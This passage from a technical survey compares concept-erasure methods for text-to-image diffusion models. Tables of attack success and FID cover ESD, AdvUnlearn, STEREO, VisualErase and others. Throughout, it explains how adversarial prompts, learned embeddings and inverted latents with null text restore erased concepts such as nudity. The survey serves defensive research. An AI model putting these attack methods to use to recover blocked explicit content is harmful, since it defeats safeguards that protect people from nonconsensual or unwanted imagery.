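| EraseDiff | 52.08 | 90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.08 | 88 |
| Scissorhands | 0.00 | 90 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, in which the concept is hidden and returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, in which something else has replaced it. They class AdvUnlearn as long-term, but this is hard to accept because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, and its denoiser should still store the concept. AdvUnlearn's low relearning score more likely reflects how hard it is to reconnect the word with the image.

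The Scissorhands result is harder to interpret because that method does change the denoiser. The model may still store the parachute concept in a form that no prompt can reach, or TINA+ may just be reproducing its input image. The existing controls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which unlearning might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers generation towards the concept, but the model could still produce it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the concept, but the model becomes much less likely to produce images of it at all, so it produces something similar instead.

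They compared the two on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. In one test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the image. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which a classifier found the erased concept, except for the last column, which gives accuracy on unrelated concepts (higher is better).

| Method | Learned embedding | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
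|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance methods. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on images of the concept, is the clearest case of destruction. The task-vector method trains the denoiser to produce more of the concept, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method each tended to replace the concept with a consistent substitute, while ESD's replacements varied, as Lu and colleagues expected.

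The results with half-finished pictures also weaken the copying objection, because they show that a model does not automatically complete whatever it receives. The original model finished the pictures successfully in 78.0% of cases and the gradient-ascent model in only 3.2%, even after ten steps. But gradient ascent also did badly on unrelated concepts, so part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

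The distinction is not always clear. STEREO resisted learned embeddings but finished 21.2% of the pictures after ten steps. The task-vector model resisted most of the tests but could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues' accuracy figures for filling in missing parts are less useful, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture they had supplied. The erased models all scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original.

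These tests support the claim that avoidance methods leave much of the visual knowledge in place. The best evidence comes from the methods' designs, the added-noise test and the cross-sex test; reconstruction is much weaker evidence. It is less clear that changing the visual knowledge would stop image-side attacks, since the dog model reconstructed churches despite having no knowledge of them.

### Forgetting a concept and refusing to output it

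Forgetting and refusal are separate aims. A model has forgotten a concept if it cannot produce that concept unless the input already contains it. It refuses a concept if its output never shows the concept, whatever the input. The dog model never learned churches, but it does not refuse them, since it can output a church when the input contains one. A generator with a perfect output filter would refuse nudity without having forgotten it, and anyone with the weights could remove the filter.

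Which aim matters more depends on the harm. Someone who uploads a Van Gogh and gets the same painting back gains nothing, so a defence of an artist's style should be judged mainly by whether the model can make new pictures in that style. For nudity, refusal matters more. A website may not want to return explicit images even when the user supplied one, and turning a photograph of a clothed person into a nude is harmful even though most of the picture comes from the input.

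The detector counts a parachute copied from the input image the same as a newly generated one. A high attack success rate is therefore enough to show that a defence has failed to block the concept. Showing that the model still stores the concept also requires a control for copying, preferably the same attack on a trained model that never learned it.

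## Adversarial training on text inputs

ESD trains a model on the concept's name, so any protection against other wordings is a side effect. Adversarial training instead searches for the text that best brings the concept back, trains the model on that text, and repeats the process. The idea comes from image classification, where training on deliberately misleading images makes classifiers harder to fool.

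### The two-level objective

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, formulate the task as two linked optimisation problems. Their method is AdvUnlearn. Write θ for the weights being trained, ê_θ(c) for the trained model's noise prediction with prompt c, and ê₀(c) for the frozen original's prediction on the same half-finished latent. The inner search looks for the hostile text c\* that makes the erased model behave most like the original did when it received the concept's name:

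c\* = the c′ near c that minimises ‖ê_θ(c′) − ê₀(c)‖²

"Near" limits how many words of the prompt the search may change. The outer update then adjusts the weights to minimise

‖ê_θ(c\*) − T(c\*)‖² + γ · average over r of ‖ê_θ(r) − ê₀(r)‖²

T is ESD's target: T(x) = ê₀(∅) − η · [ê₀(x) − ê₀(∅)]. The second term of the loss, weighted by γ, protects utility by penalising any change in the model's response to retained prompts r, which are unrelated to the concept.

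In the earlier example, the frozen copy predicted 0.2 with null text and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". Suppose the model being trained still predicts 0.45 for some other phrase. The inner search picks that phrase because 0.45 is close to 0.5. If the frozen copy predicts 0.4 for the phrase, the target with η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The outer update then pulls the prediction down from 0.45 towards 0, so the next search has to find a different phrase.

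Neither problem has an exact solution, so training alternates between them. The resulting model resists the texts that the search found, and a weak search leaves gaps that a better attacker can use.

### AdvUnlearn step by step

Each round of AdvUnlearn begins by putting one randomly initialized word vector in front of the concept's prompt. The vector need not match any real word. AdvUnlearn adjusts it in 30 small steps to bring the erased model's prediction closer to the original model's. It then updates the erased model's weights once, using this adversarial prompt and five prompts for content the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues run 1,000 rounds.

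They arrived at this design after simpler versions had failed. The table gives their results for nudity, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack.

| Training | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with inner search | Denoiser | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| ESD with inner search and retained prompts | Denoiser | 64.79 | 19.88 |
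| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adding the search to ESD lowered the attack success rate by about 30 points, but it also damaged ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues therefore compiled 243 retained prompts of the form "a photo of [object]" and had a language model discard any related to the concept being removed. Using these prompts restored most of the image quality but raised the attack success rate again by about 21 points.

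Moving the training to the text encoder gave a much better compromise. Zhang and colleagues tried it because the encoder has fewer parameters and converges faster, earlier work had traced much of the control over visual content to it, and other generators can reuse a trained encoder. But even without the search, plain ESD on the text encoder cut the success rate to 3.52%, though it also ruined the images. The choice of the text encoder may therefore account for much of AdvUnlearn's resistance, and these figures don't separate its effect from that of the search.

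The search is slow. A round takes 78.57 seconds on one workstation graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. A version with a single search step takes 12.13 seconds per round, or about three and a half hours in total, but raises the attack success rate to 28.87%.

Nudity was the hardest concept. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 2% of attempts on Van Gogh's style and 6% on churches, and FID stayed at 16.96 and 18.06, respectively. Training the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but resistance to attacks on nudity kept improving as more layers were trained.

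The reusable encoder lowered the attack success rate on nudity from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a more distantly related model.

Learned embeddings outperformed every prompt attack, recovering nudity in 39.44% of attempts and the other five concepts in 24% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues did not find this surprising, since Textual Inversion was built to represent things absent from a model's training data. The result is still awkward for AdvUnlearn, because its search covers artificial word vectors and a vector fitted to images got past the defence anyway.

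### Other ways to search and remove

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used adversarial training on text inputs before AdvUnlearn did. It leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small trainable module after each cross-attention layer of the denoiser. The modules amount to 0.37% of the denoiser's parameters. Training alternates between the modules, which are trained to match ESD's target, and an adversarial embedding appended to the concept's name, which is trained to restore the original prediction. To protect utility, Receler uses the cross-attention maps to find the image regions that respond to the concept's name, and penalises any module output outside them. If the erased concept is "car" and a prompt asks for a car beside a tree, the modules should change the car and leave the tree.

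*R.A.C.E*, by Kim, Min and Yang, reduces the computation needed for the adversarial search. It adds a small perturbation δ, with every entry within a fixed bound, to the text encoder's output c for the concept. A diffusion model's noise prediction at a single noise level can be enough to identify what an image shows, and Kim and colleagues found that an attack at one level could make ESD's model generate nudity again. Each training round therefore searches at only one level, then trains the denoiser to give ESD's target for c + δ, so that c and the embeddings around it stop producing the concept.

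RACE uses no retained prompts, and its utility suffers. After RACE erased parachutes, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of the model's images, compared with 57% for ESD. Kim and colleagues tried a penalty on weight changes, but it improved FID only from 25.16 to 24.42 and let UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity rise from 47% back to 62%. Erasing related words such as "nude" and "bare" as well barely lowered the success rate, from 47% to 46%, and worsened FID from 25.16 to 30.97.

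*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates the search for adversarial embeddings from the final removal of the concept. It first alternates between erasing the concept and fitting a new embedding that restores it, using images of the concept generated by the original model. By the end of this stage, repeated erasing had damaged the model, raising FID from 14.13 to 50.32, and learned embeddings still recovered nudity in 54.73% of attempts. The method therefore discards the damaged model and keeps only the embeddings.

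The second stage starts again from the original weights and removes the concept once. Leaving out a rescaling step, the training target is

ê₀(∅) + s · [ê₀(a) − ê₀(∅)] − s · average over i of [ê₀(p_i) − ê₀(∅)]

where the p_i are the hostile embeddings, s is a strength, and a is an anchor prompt that puts the concept in an ordinary setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Adding the anchor's direction and subtracting the parachute's leaves mostly sky.

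When training used this target but no hostile embeddings, learned embeddings recovered nudity in 46.31% of attempts, compared with 86.31% for ESD. Adding one hostile embedding to the training lowered the rate to 8.42%, and adding two lowered it to 4.21%. Both the target and the search for hostile embeddings therefore contribute, and very few embeddings are needed. In the same test, learned embeddings recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn's model in 66.31% of attempts. *SuMa* (2025) also describes AdvUnlearn and RACE as vulnerable to learned embeddings, and STEREO as resistant with some loss of image quality. Srivatsan and colleagues expect that removing several concepts at once will be difficult.

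A cheap search can also miss the concept it is looking for. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared hostile embeddings found with many random noise samples against those found with few. With only one sample, as in RACE, the resulting images matched the concept less well. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample and adds a term for meaning. Its inner search minimises

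‖n − ê_θ(c′)‖² + λ · [1 − sim(E₀(c), E₀(c′))]

where n is the noise actually present in the latent, E₀ is the original text encoder, and sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two encodings point the same way. The second term keeps the hostile text close to the concept in meaning.

The outer update trains only the text encoder and compares its outputs directly, without running the denoiser, which helps explain why S-GRACE needs only four minutes per concept. The update pushes the encoding of the hostile text away from the concept but keeps it near its former position, so that the concept turns into something similar instead of something arbitrary. Another term holds the encodings of neighbouring harmless words in place.

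The results are sensitive to the balance between these terms. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 73.94% of attempts with λ = 0, 12.68% with λ = 0.1, and 37.32% with λ = 0.5. Removing either of the terms that limit the change reduced the rate to zero but raised FID to about 90. Yin and colleagues point out that a model that cannot generate coherent images is only trivially robust. Broad concepts also remain difficult, and UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 73.47% of attempts on illegal activity. S-GRACE also remains vulnerable to learned embeddings.

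Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found that erasing the word "nudity" with ESD strongly changed the model's response to "nudity" and "naked" but barely changed its response to "sexual" or "erotic". Because one word represents a whole concept poorly, AEGIS optimises a second embedding, meant to lie near the centre of these related words, and uses it in place of the concept's name in ESD's target. This replacement is the most important part of the method. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity rose from 8.45% to 52.11%.

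AEGIS protects utility without retained prompts by limiting how far the weights move. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_r = θ − θ₀ the displacement from the original weights θ₀. When an erasing step would carry the weights further away, AEGIS replaces g_e with

g_e − ω · (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

This cancels a fraction ω of the outward movement. If a step would take the weights three units further out and four units sideways, ω = 1 leaves only the sideways movement. The fraction starts at zero so that early training is mainly for removal.

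*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder against a small classifier instead of searching for adversarial prompts. It pairs each prompt that contains the concept with harmless prompts that keep the rest of the scene. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from their encodings, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss discourages changes to the encodings of the harmless prompts, and training takes five seconds.

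The method rests on an inequality:

risk on concept prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + ½d

Risk is the probability that the output shows the concept. The quantity ½d is the largest difference, over a class of classifiers, between the rates at which a classifier flags encodings from the two groups. If the best classifier flags 60% of the concept prompts and 55% of the harmless ones, and harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, concept prompts can produce it at most 6% of the time. The bound applies to the average over a set of prompts, so it does not limit what an attacker can do with the single worst prompt.

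### Results and utility costs

The next table compares each method with ESD in the same set of nudity tests. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, except in TEA's row, which averages results over three fixed sets of hostile prompts. The figures come from each method's own paper, except Receler's, which Yin and colleagues measured.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success, ESD / method (%) | FID, ESD / method |
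|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | Modules added to the denoiser | 80.00 / 42.25 | 14.36 / 14.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 73.24 / 21.13 | 18.18 / 19.34 |
| RACE | Denoiser | 80 / 47 | 18.88 / 25.16 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 43.15 / 4.21 | 14.49 / 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 80.00 / 12.68 | 14.36 / 15.01 |
| AEGIS | Denoiser | 73.24 / 8.45 | 18.18 / 17.43 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 32.62 / 1.14 | 11.96 / 13.96 |

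The rows can't be read as a ranking, because ESD's rate under UnlearnDiffAtk runs from 43% to 80% depending on who ran the test, and Li and colleagues put Receler at 64.79% instead of 42.25%. They also list AdvUnlearn with a success rate of 64.79% and an FID of 19.34, but in the AdvUnlearn paper those figures belong to two different versions, one that trains the denoiser and one that trains the text encoder. AEGIS's rate is still lower than the better version's 21.13%, but by a much smaller margin. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS's rate rose to 26.76%.

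TEA improves on AdvUnlearn mainly in speed and utility. On the same fixed prompts, AdvUnlearn's average was 1.38%, almost as low as TEA's. TEA's images matched ordinary captions better, with a CLIP score of 30.72, compared with 29.17 for AdvUnlearn and 31.45 for the original model.

All the methods except RACE appear to gain robustness without worsening FID much, but FID on everyday captions can miss damage to particular concepts. STEREO's FID is only about one point worse than ESD's, yet STEREO did clearly worse than ESD on unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues' tests.

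### Why the protection may not extend to images

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and TEA leave the denoiser's weights unchanged, so they largely share UCE's weakness when an image comes with null text. The text encoder can still help when the prompt names the concept, since its altered vectors no longer steer generation towards it. AdvUnlearn's poor performance against REFORGE's images is to be expected from this design.

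A separate text encoder is also easy to replace. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a standard public encoder, so anyone who has the model's files can put the original encoder back. This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion itself, because the whole original model is public. It would matter if a developer built a new model on a standard encoder and released only the erased version, because the download would include the denoiser with the concept intact. Text-encoder methods therefore suit a hosted service better than a model released for download.

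TEA's bound is explicitly limited to text inputs, because Farashah and colleagues assume that the initial random noise is independent of the prompt. An attacker who supplies an inverted latent chooses that noise, so the bound no longer applies, however well the encoder has been aligned.

Methods that train the denoiser have a better chance against image-based attacks, because their updates can affect how it handles the latent. RACE even trains on partially denoised latents generated from the concept's own prompt, so the concept is probably visible in many of them. But the erasing losses in these methods always score the denoiser's prediction with adversarial text, never with the same latent and an empty prompt, so any protection in that case is a by-product. AEGIS may even weaken that protection, because its limit on weight changes preserves whatever the erasing loss does not need to change.

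Lu and colleagues' tests of STEREO support part of this argument. STEREO's model completed half-finished pictures of the concept much less often than ESD's did. Training the denoiser carried over to latents that already held part of the concept, though some of the resistance may come from the general damage that the same study measured.

TINA+, which uses null text, was much more successful against STEREO. For artistic styles, STEREO trains only the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt, so there was little reason to expect protection when the prompt is empty. Some of TINA+'s recoveries may also be copies of the input image. Receler changes the denoiser too, but its modules act on the output of cross-attention, and inverted latents with null text usually defeated them.

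Training the denoiser therefore seems to help, but robustness depends on the inputs used to compute the training loss as well as on which component is trained.

### Extending the search to images or latents

The obvious remedy is to extend the inner search to images or latents as well as text, but none of the seven methods does this. STEREO comes closest because its search uses pictures of the concept, but only as fixed targets for fitting a text embedding.

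Such a search could not simply reuse ESD's target. With an empty prompt in place of the concept's name, the target becomes

ê₀(∅) − η · [ê₀(∅) − ê₀(∅)] = ê₀(∅)

which is what the original model already predicts. The loss would be zero before training began, even for a latent that plainly contains the concept. The training would need another target, for example one that steers the empty-prompt prediction away from the concept's name.

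Changing the empty-prompt prediction has a side effect, however, because guidance uses it in every ordinary generation. The guidance formula can also be written as

g · ê(c) − (g − 1) · ê(∅)

With g = 7.5, a common setting, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of −6.5. If training shifts that prediction by 0.1 away from the concept but leaves the prediction for some prompt unchanged, the guided result for that prompt moves by 0.65 towards the concept. The training would have to adjust both predictions together, on a wide range of prompts, to avoid making text attacks easier.

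The search space is also much larger. A word vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, while a latent has 16,384 and can contain the concept itself. An unrestricted search would soon converge on latents that are little more than noisy pictures of the concept. Training against those would teach the model not to reproduce the concept even when the user supplies it. This is hard to do without damaging legitimate edits, such as retouching a beach photograph. Retained prompts would not protect those edits, so the training would also need retained images, including harmless ones that resemble the concept.

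The computation required is a further obstacle. AdvUnlearn's timings imply that each step of its text search takes about 2.3 seconds, and each step evaluates a prediction at only one noise level. An image search that evaluated the finished picture would have to run the whole denoising process at every step, adding to a training run that already takes 22 hours. Searching at one noise level, as RACE does, could reduce the computation. But Yin and colleagues' comparison suggests that searches using less computation find weaker attacks, and such a search over latents would probably miss more because there are so many more directions to explore.

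## Training that changes the visual side of generation

A developer can train a denoiser on pictures of a concept without searching for attacks, as long as the training target also works with an empty prompt. ESD's target does not, because it produces no change when the prompt is empty. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets a target by pairing each picture of the concept with a picture of the same scene without it. The same group built TINA and concluded from it that unlearning leaves visual knowledge in place.

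### A second picture as the target

For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues made ten realistic versions of each of 100 source pictures, using outlines and a depth map to keep the layout. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50 pictures with an invented one that had the same pose, expression and lighting. For nudity, they used an inpainting model, which fills in a marked part of a picture, to add clothing to 109 pictures. In the face and clothing edits, every pixel outside the edited area comes from the source, so the two pictures differ little except in the concept. They also tried generating pictures from matching captions with a GPT-based service, but the poses, objects and viewpoints changed too, and training on those pairs would have mixed these changes with the removal of the concept.

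The method encodes the source picture as a latent z_s and its counterpart as z_r, then mixes z_s with noise e in the usual way to get z_t. A denoiser that predicts the noise n implies a clean latent of (z_t − √(1 − a) · n) / √a. Setting this equal to z_r and solving for n gives the training target:

n_r = (z_t − √a · z_r) / √(1 − a) = e + √(a / (1 − a)) · (z_s − z_r)

The target is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to remove the concept along with the noise. Suppose that at one point the source latent is 1.0, the counterpart is 0.4 and the noise is 0.5. With a = 0.25, the multiple is 0.58, so the target is 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.6, or about 0.85. A denoiser that predicts 0.85 instead of 0.5 produces the counterpart's clean value of 0.4.

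The multiplier is 3 when a = 0.9 but only about 0.07 at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule, where a is about 0.005. Training therefore pushes the denoiser to change its output little for near-pure noise and a lot for a lightly noised picture, the stage at which an uploaded image would enter the process. This trains refusal as well as forgetting, because the denoiser has to replace the concept even when its input plainly contains it.

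VisualErase applies the same target with the source picture's prompt c and with null text. Its loss is

½ ‖ê_θ(z_t, c) − n_r‖² + ½ ‖ê_θ(z_t, ∅) − n_r‖² + ‖ê_θ(r_t, x) − ê₀(r_t, x)‖²

Here r_t is the counterpart's latent with noise added, and x is either c or null text, chosen at random. The last term protects utility by keeping the model's predictions for the counterpart close to those of the frozen original.

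Xiang and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on Van Gogh's style. With the prompted term alone, TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of cases. The unprompted term alone reduced this to 2%, and using both terms reduced it to zero. But without the retention term, using both raised FID from the original model's 14.0 to 22.0. Adding the retention term brought it down to 14.7.

Training both predictions also keeps guidance from pushing the result back towards the concept. When both equal n_r, the guided result is g · n_r − (g − 1) · n_r = n_r at any guidance strength g. This holds only for prompts whose predictions have also moved to n_r. Xiang and colleagues didn't report text attacks on the version with only the unprompted term, so the size of the side effect is unknown.

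Robustness also depends on which layers are trained. Training only W_K and W_V, the matrices that UCE edits, with the full loss still let TINA+ succeed in 46% of cases. Training only self-attention stopped TINA+ but let UnlearnDiffAtk recover the style in three of 50 cases. For styles and faces, VisualErase trains both self-attention and cross-attention layers. For nudity, it trains the 10% of weights outside cross-attention that most affect the loss.

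### Results under seven attacks

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in percent for the original model, then for VisualErase.

| Attack | Attacker's input | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Prompt | 40.0 / 0.0 | 38.0 / 0.0 | 31.4 / 0.0 |
| MMA | Prompt | 40.0 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 0.0 | 34.8 / 0.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt | 90.0 / 0.0 | 56.0 / 4.0 | 70.5 / 0.0 |
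| P4D | Prompt | 94.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 4.0 | 40.7 / 0.0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompt | 96.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 8.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 |
| CCE | Learned embedding | 60.0 / 0.0 | 84.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
| TINA+ | Inverted latent, null text | 76.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 6.0 | 42.4 / 0.0 |

Only TINA+ tests image-side robustness, since CCE's learned embedding enters through the text input. STEREO had already held the six text-based attacks to 4% or less on all three concepts, so VisualErase's main advance is its resistance to TINA+.

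That advance is large, and the copying objection doesn't weaken it. Copying can inflate an attack's success rate, but here the model failed to return the concept even from latents fitted to pictures of it. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from a single image-side attack, designed by the same group, and no test used an uploaded picture or combined an image with a prompt. TINA+ also searches for its latents on the erased model, so a failed search does not prove that no suitable latent exists. Trying latents computed on the original model would be an easy further test.

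The zero for nudity depends on how Xiang and colleagues counted nude images. They found that NudeNet, the usual detector, flagged censor-like blurs, male torsos and covered people, so they combined it with two questions to a vision-language model. On the 83 labelled images used to set the combined rule's thresholds, the rule raised no false alarms but missed four of 19 nude images. It is also stricter than NudeNet alone, lowering TINA+'s measured success against the original model from 100% to 42.4%.

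With NudeNet alone, TINA+ succeeded against VisualErase in 19.5% of cases, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 30.5%. TINA+'s rates against the eight other unlearning methods ranged from 73.7% to 100%, so VisualErase resists TINA+ best under either count. But three of the other methods have lower NudeNet rates than VisualErase against UnlearnDiffAtk, including AdvUnlearn at 23.2%. Some of VisualErase's outputs show added clothing, and others have a blur where the anatomy would be.

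On ordinary captions, VisualErase kept FID at 14.7 after removing the style, 13.8 after removing the singer and 15.5 after removing nudity. CLIP scores stayed within 0.1 of the original model's 26.6. Removing the style took 14.2 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, not counting the time to make the pairs.

### Moving the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept

An earlier method also trains the empty-prompt prediction, but in the opposite direction. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, wanted to stop people from editing pictures of a removed character. A request such as "add sunglasses" doesn't name the character, so it doesn't trigger an edit tied to the name. Leaving out a correction for related concepts, ACE's target for the empty-prompt prediction is

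ê₀(∅) + η · [ê₀(c) − ê₀(∅)]

This moves the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept. Guidance subtracts that prediction, so the guided result moves away from the concept whatever the user types. In the earlier example, the target with η = 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With g = 7.5, this lowers the guided result by 6.5 × 0.3, or 1.95.

Wang and colleagues erased ten cartoon characters, one per model, and edited pictures of them with LEDITS++, a standard editing tool. The average CLIP match between the edited picture and the character's name was 0.308 for the original model and 0.274 for ACE. Five other methods, including ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn, scored between 0.300 and 0.310, so they barely affected editing. ACE affected editing only partially. It lowered the score for pictures generated from prompts much more, from 0.301 to 0.175.

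ACE is probably a poor defence against inverted latents with null text. Guidance has no effect with null text, so the image is generated from the unconditional prediction, which ACE's training has moved towards the concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the concept more likely to appear, and they correct for it by subtracting the direction of a randomly chosen related concept. They did not test the correction against this attack. VisualErase is the safer design here because its target does not depend on guidance.

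### Concepts that return without an attacker

Some of the random starting noise used in ordinary generation can bring back an erased concept. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 nudity prompts with one fixed starting noise each, then with 20 random ones. For prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed noise, nudity appeared in 7% of the new images from ESD, 22% from MACE, 25% from UCE and 55% from FMN, a method that suppresses attention to the concept.

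ESD failed in 14.0% of images with fixed noise and 12.75% with random noise, so the fixed-noise test did not understate the average failure rate. However, passing once does not show that a prompt is safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues explain the failures by how little of the noise space unlearning explores. Most random draws no longer produce the concept after some training, so updates based on them teach the model little. Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, draws 20 initial latents at each step, generates an image from each with the current model and has a classifier score how clearly the concept appears. If A_i is the score of image i and Ā is the average, the weight of that image in the unlearning loss is

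w_i = A_i / (Ā + γ)

The small constant γ prevents division by zero once the concept has almost disappeared. Only the four images with the highest weights contribute to the update. If four images score 0.8 and the other sixteen score 0.05, the average is 0.2, so those four have weights of about 4. The loss stays the same, so the sampling works with any unlearning method that trains step by step.

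The next table gives results without and then with Adaptive Noise Sampling. Failures are out of 4,000 images, and the return rate covers only prompts that had passed the fixed-noise test. The EAP method tries to protect the concepts that unlearning damages most easily.

| Method | Failures | Return rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 / 201 | 7 / 2 | 18.49 / 18.32 |
| ACE | 491 / 60 | 4 / 0.5 | 18.45 / 18.97 |
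| EAP | 1,142 / 638 | 25 / 10 | 16.70 / 17.75 |
| Receler | 693 / 326 | 12 / 6 | 18.66 / 17.27 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues trained with one nudity detector and tested with another, which makes it less likely that the measured gains came only from fooling the first. Five human annotators also found less nudity, but the size of the reduction did not always match the detector's results. They found nudity in 2.75% of images from the improved ESD, down from 24%, and in 21.8% from the improved Receler, down from 33%. The method also helped on two newer generators but left many failures. The count fell from 1,245 to 938 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 1,002 to 703 on FLUX.1.

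These results matter for deliberate attacks because an attacker can keep drawing new random noise. If each draw has a 2% chance of restoring the concept, the chance that at least one of fifty independent draws restores it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real failures cluster on certain prompts, so this figure will vary, but an attacker who can choose the latent can always do at least as well as random drawing. Frequent failures under random noise are therefore evidence against a claim of image-side robustness.

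Passing the random-noise test is much weaker evidence that the removal is robust, because twenty random draws are very unlikely to land near a latent inverted from a particular picture. The training also always uses a prompt for the concept, never null text. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested two text attacks but no inverted latents, and they describe their result as a consistent reduction in failures rather than certified worst-case removal.

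The method is still a small step towards the latent search that text-based adversarial training lacks. It chooses among candidates using only forward passes, but scanning 20 candidates takes about 44 seconds per training step. The total time for ESD rose from about four and a half hours to seven and a half. A natural extension would add inverted latents to the candidates and also score them with null text, using a loss that still works with null text.

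### What pictures add to words

Two other methods use pictures to describe the concept more fully, but training still works through the text-conditioned prediction. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) base Co-Erasing on the observation that words describe nudity poorly. In their examples, the words "rhodesian" and "birth" produced nude images. They also found that nude images from erased models were more similar to pictures of nudity than to the word "nudity". That comparison is weak evidence, because CLIP tends to place images nearer to other images than to text.

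Co-Erasing has the original model generate 200 pictures of nudity. At each training step, an image encoder turns one of them into four vectors, which enter the denoiser alongside the text through a second set of cross-attention matrices. The training target is ESD's, with c standing for the word and the picture together. After training, the developer discards the image branch.

A picture of a church may also contain trees, and training on it could damage the model's ability to generate both. A refinement step therefore compares the picture's features with the word "church" and keeps those that match, such as the cross and the Gothic windows.

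For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 76.05% after training on the word alone, 32.60% with pictures added, and 16.96% with refinement as well. FID rose from 17.29 to 22.98 with pictures, then fell to 18.77 with refinement. Some of the drop in attack success may come from describing the concept more broadly. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained on ten words instead of one, the success rate was 29.66% and FID was 17.83. That success rate is slightly lower than with one word and unrefined pictures, and there was less loss of image quality, so the case for using pictures depends on the refined version.

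*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents TICoE, which also broadens the text description. A language model writes varied prompts for the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and each training step uses a random weighted average of their encodings. A small added network combines each picture's noised latent with copies scaled to 75% and 50% of its size, so that training covers both fine detail and overall context. The denoiser then learns ESD's target for the combined latent.

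For guns, removing the varied prompts raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 2% to 38%, while removing the multi-scale picture features raised it to 16%, so the prompts seem to contribute more than the picture features. Nudity remained difficult to remove, with success rates of 42% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 40% for P4D. The attack success rate against Co-Erasing in the same test was 56%, much higher than the Co-Erasing paper reports, probably in part because TICoE's test also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies.

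Neither method was tested against image inputs. Co-Erasing was tested against prompts and learned embeddings, and TICoE only against prompts. Their designs also give limited reason to expect protection when the prompt is empty. Both use the frozen model's empty-prompt prediction to compute the target, but neither trains the new model's own empty-prompt prediction. TICoE does train on latents made from pictures of the concept, which might help when an attacker supplies both a picture and a prompt.

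### Damage to look-alike concepts

Guns and cameras can have similar outlines, and people hold them in similar ways. Training a model on pictures of guns to erase them can therefore also weaken its ability to generate the shapes and poses found in pictures of cameras. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured this effect by erasing guns or tench and checking whether the model could still generate related objects. The table gives the percentage preserved, and its last column gives FID on ordinary captions after erasing guns.

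| Method | Phone | Camera | Umbrella | Whale | Goldfish | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.96 | 92.54 | 96.30 | 97.78 | 98.15 | – |
| ESD | 79.59 | 68.25 | 92.59 | 75.56 | 75.93 | 31.76 |
| UCE | 93.88 | 87.30 | 94.44 | 75.56 | 59.62 | 35.56 |
| Co-Erasing | 53.06 | 39.68 | 55.56 | 60.00 | 48.15 | 35.94 |
| TICoE | 95.91 | 92.06 | 96.30 | 95.45 | 96.30 | 30.86 |

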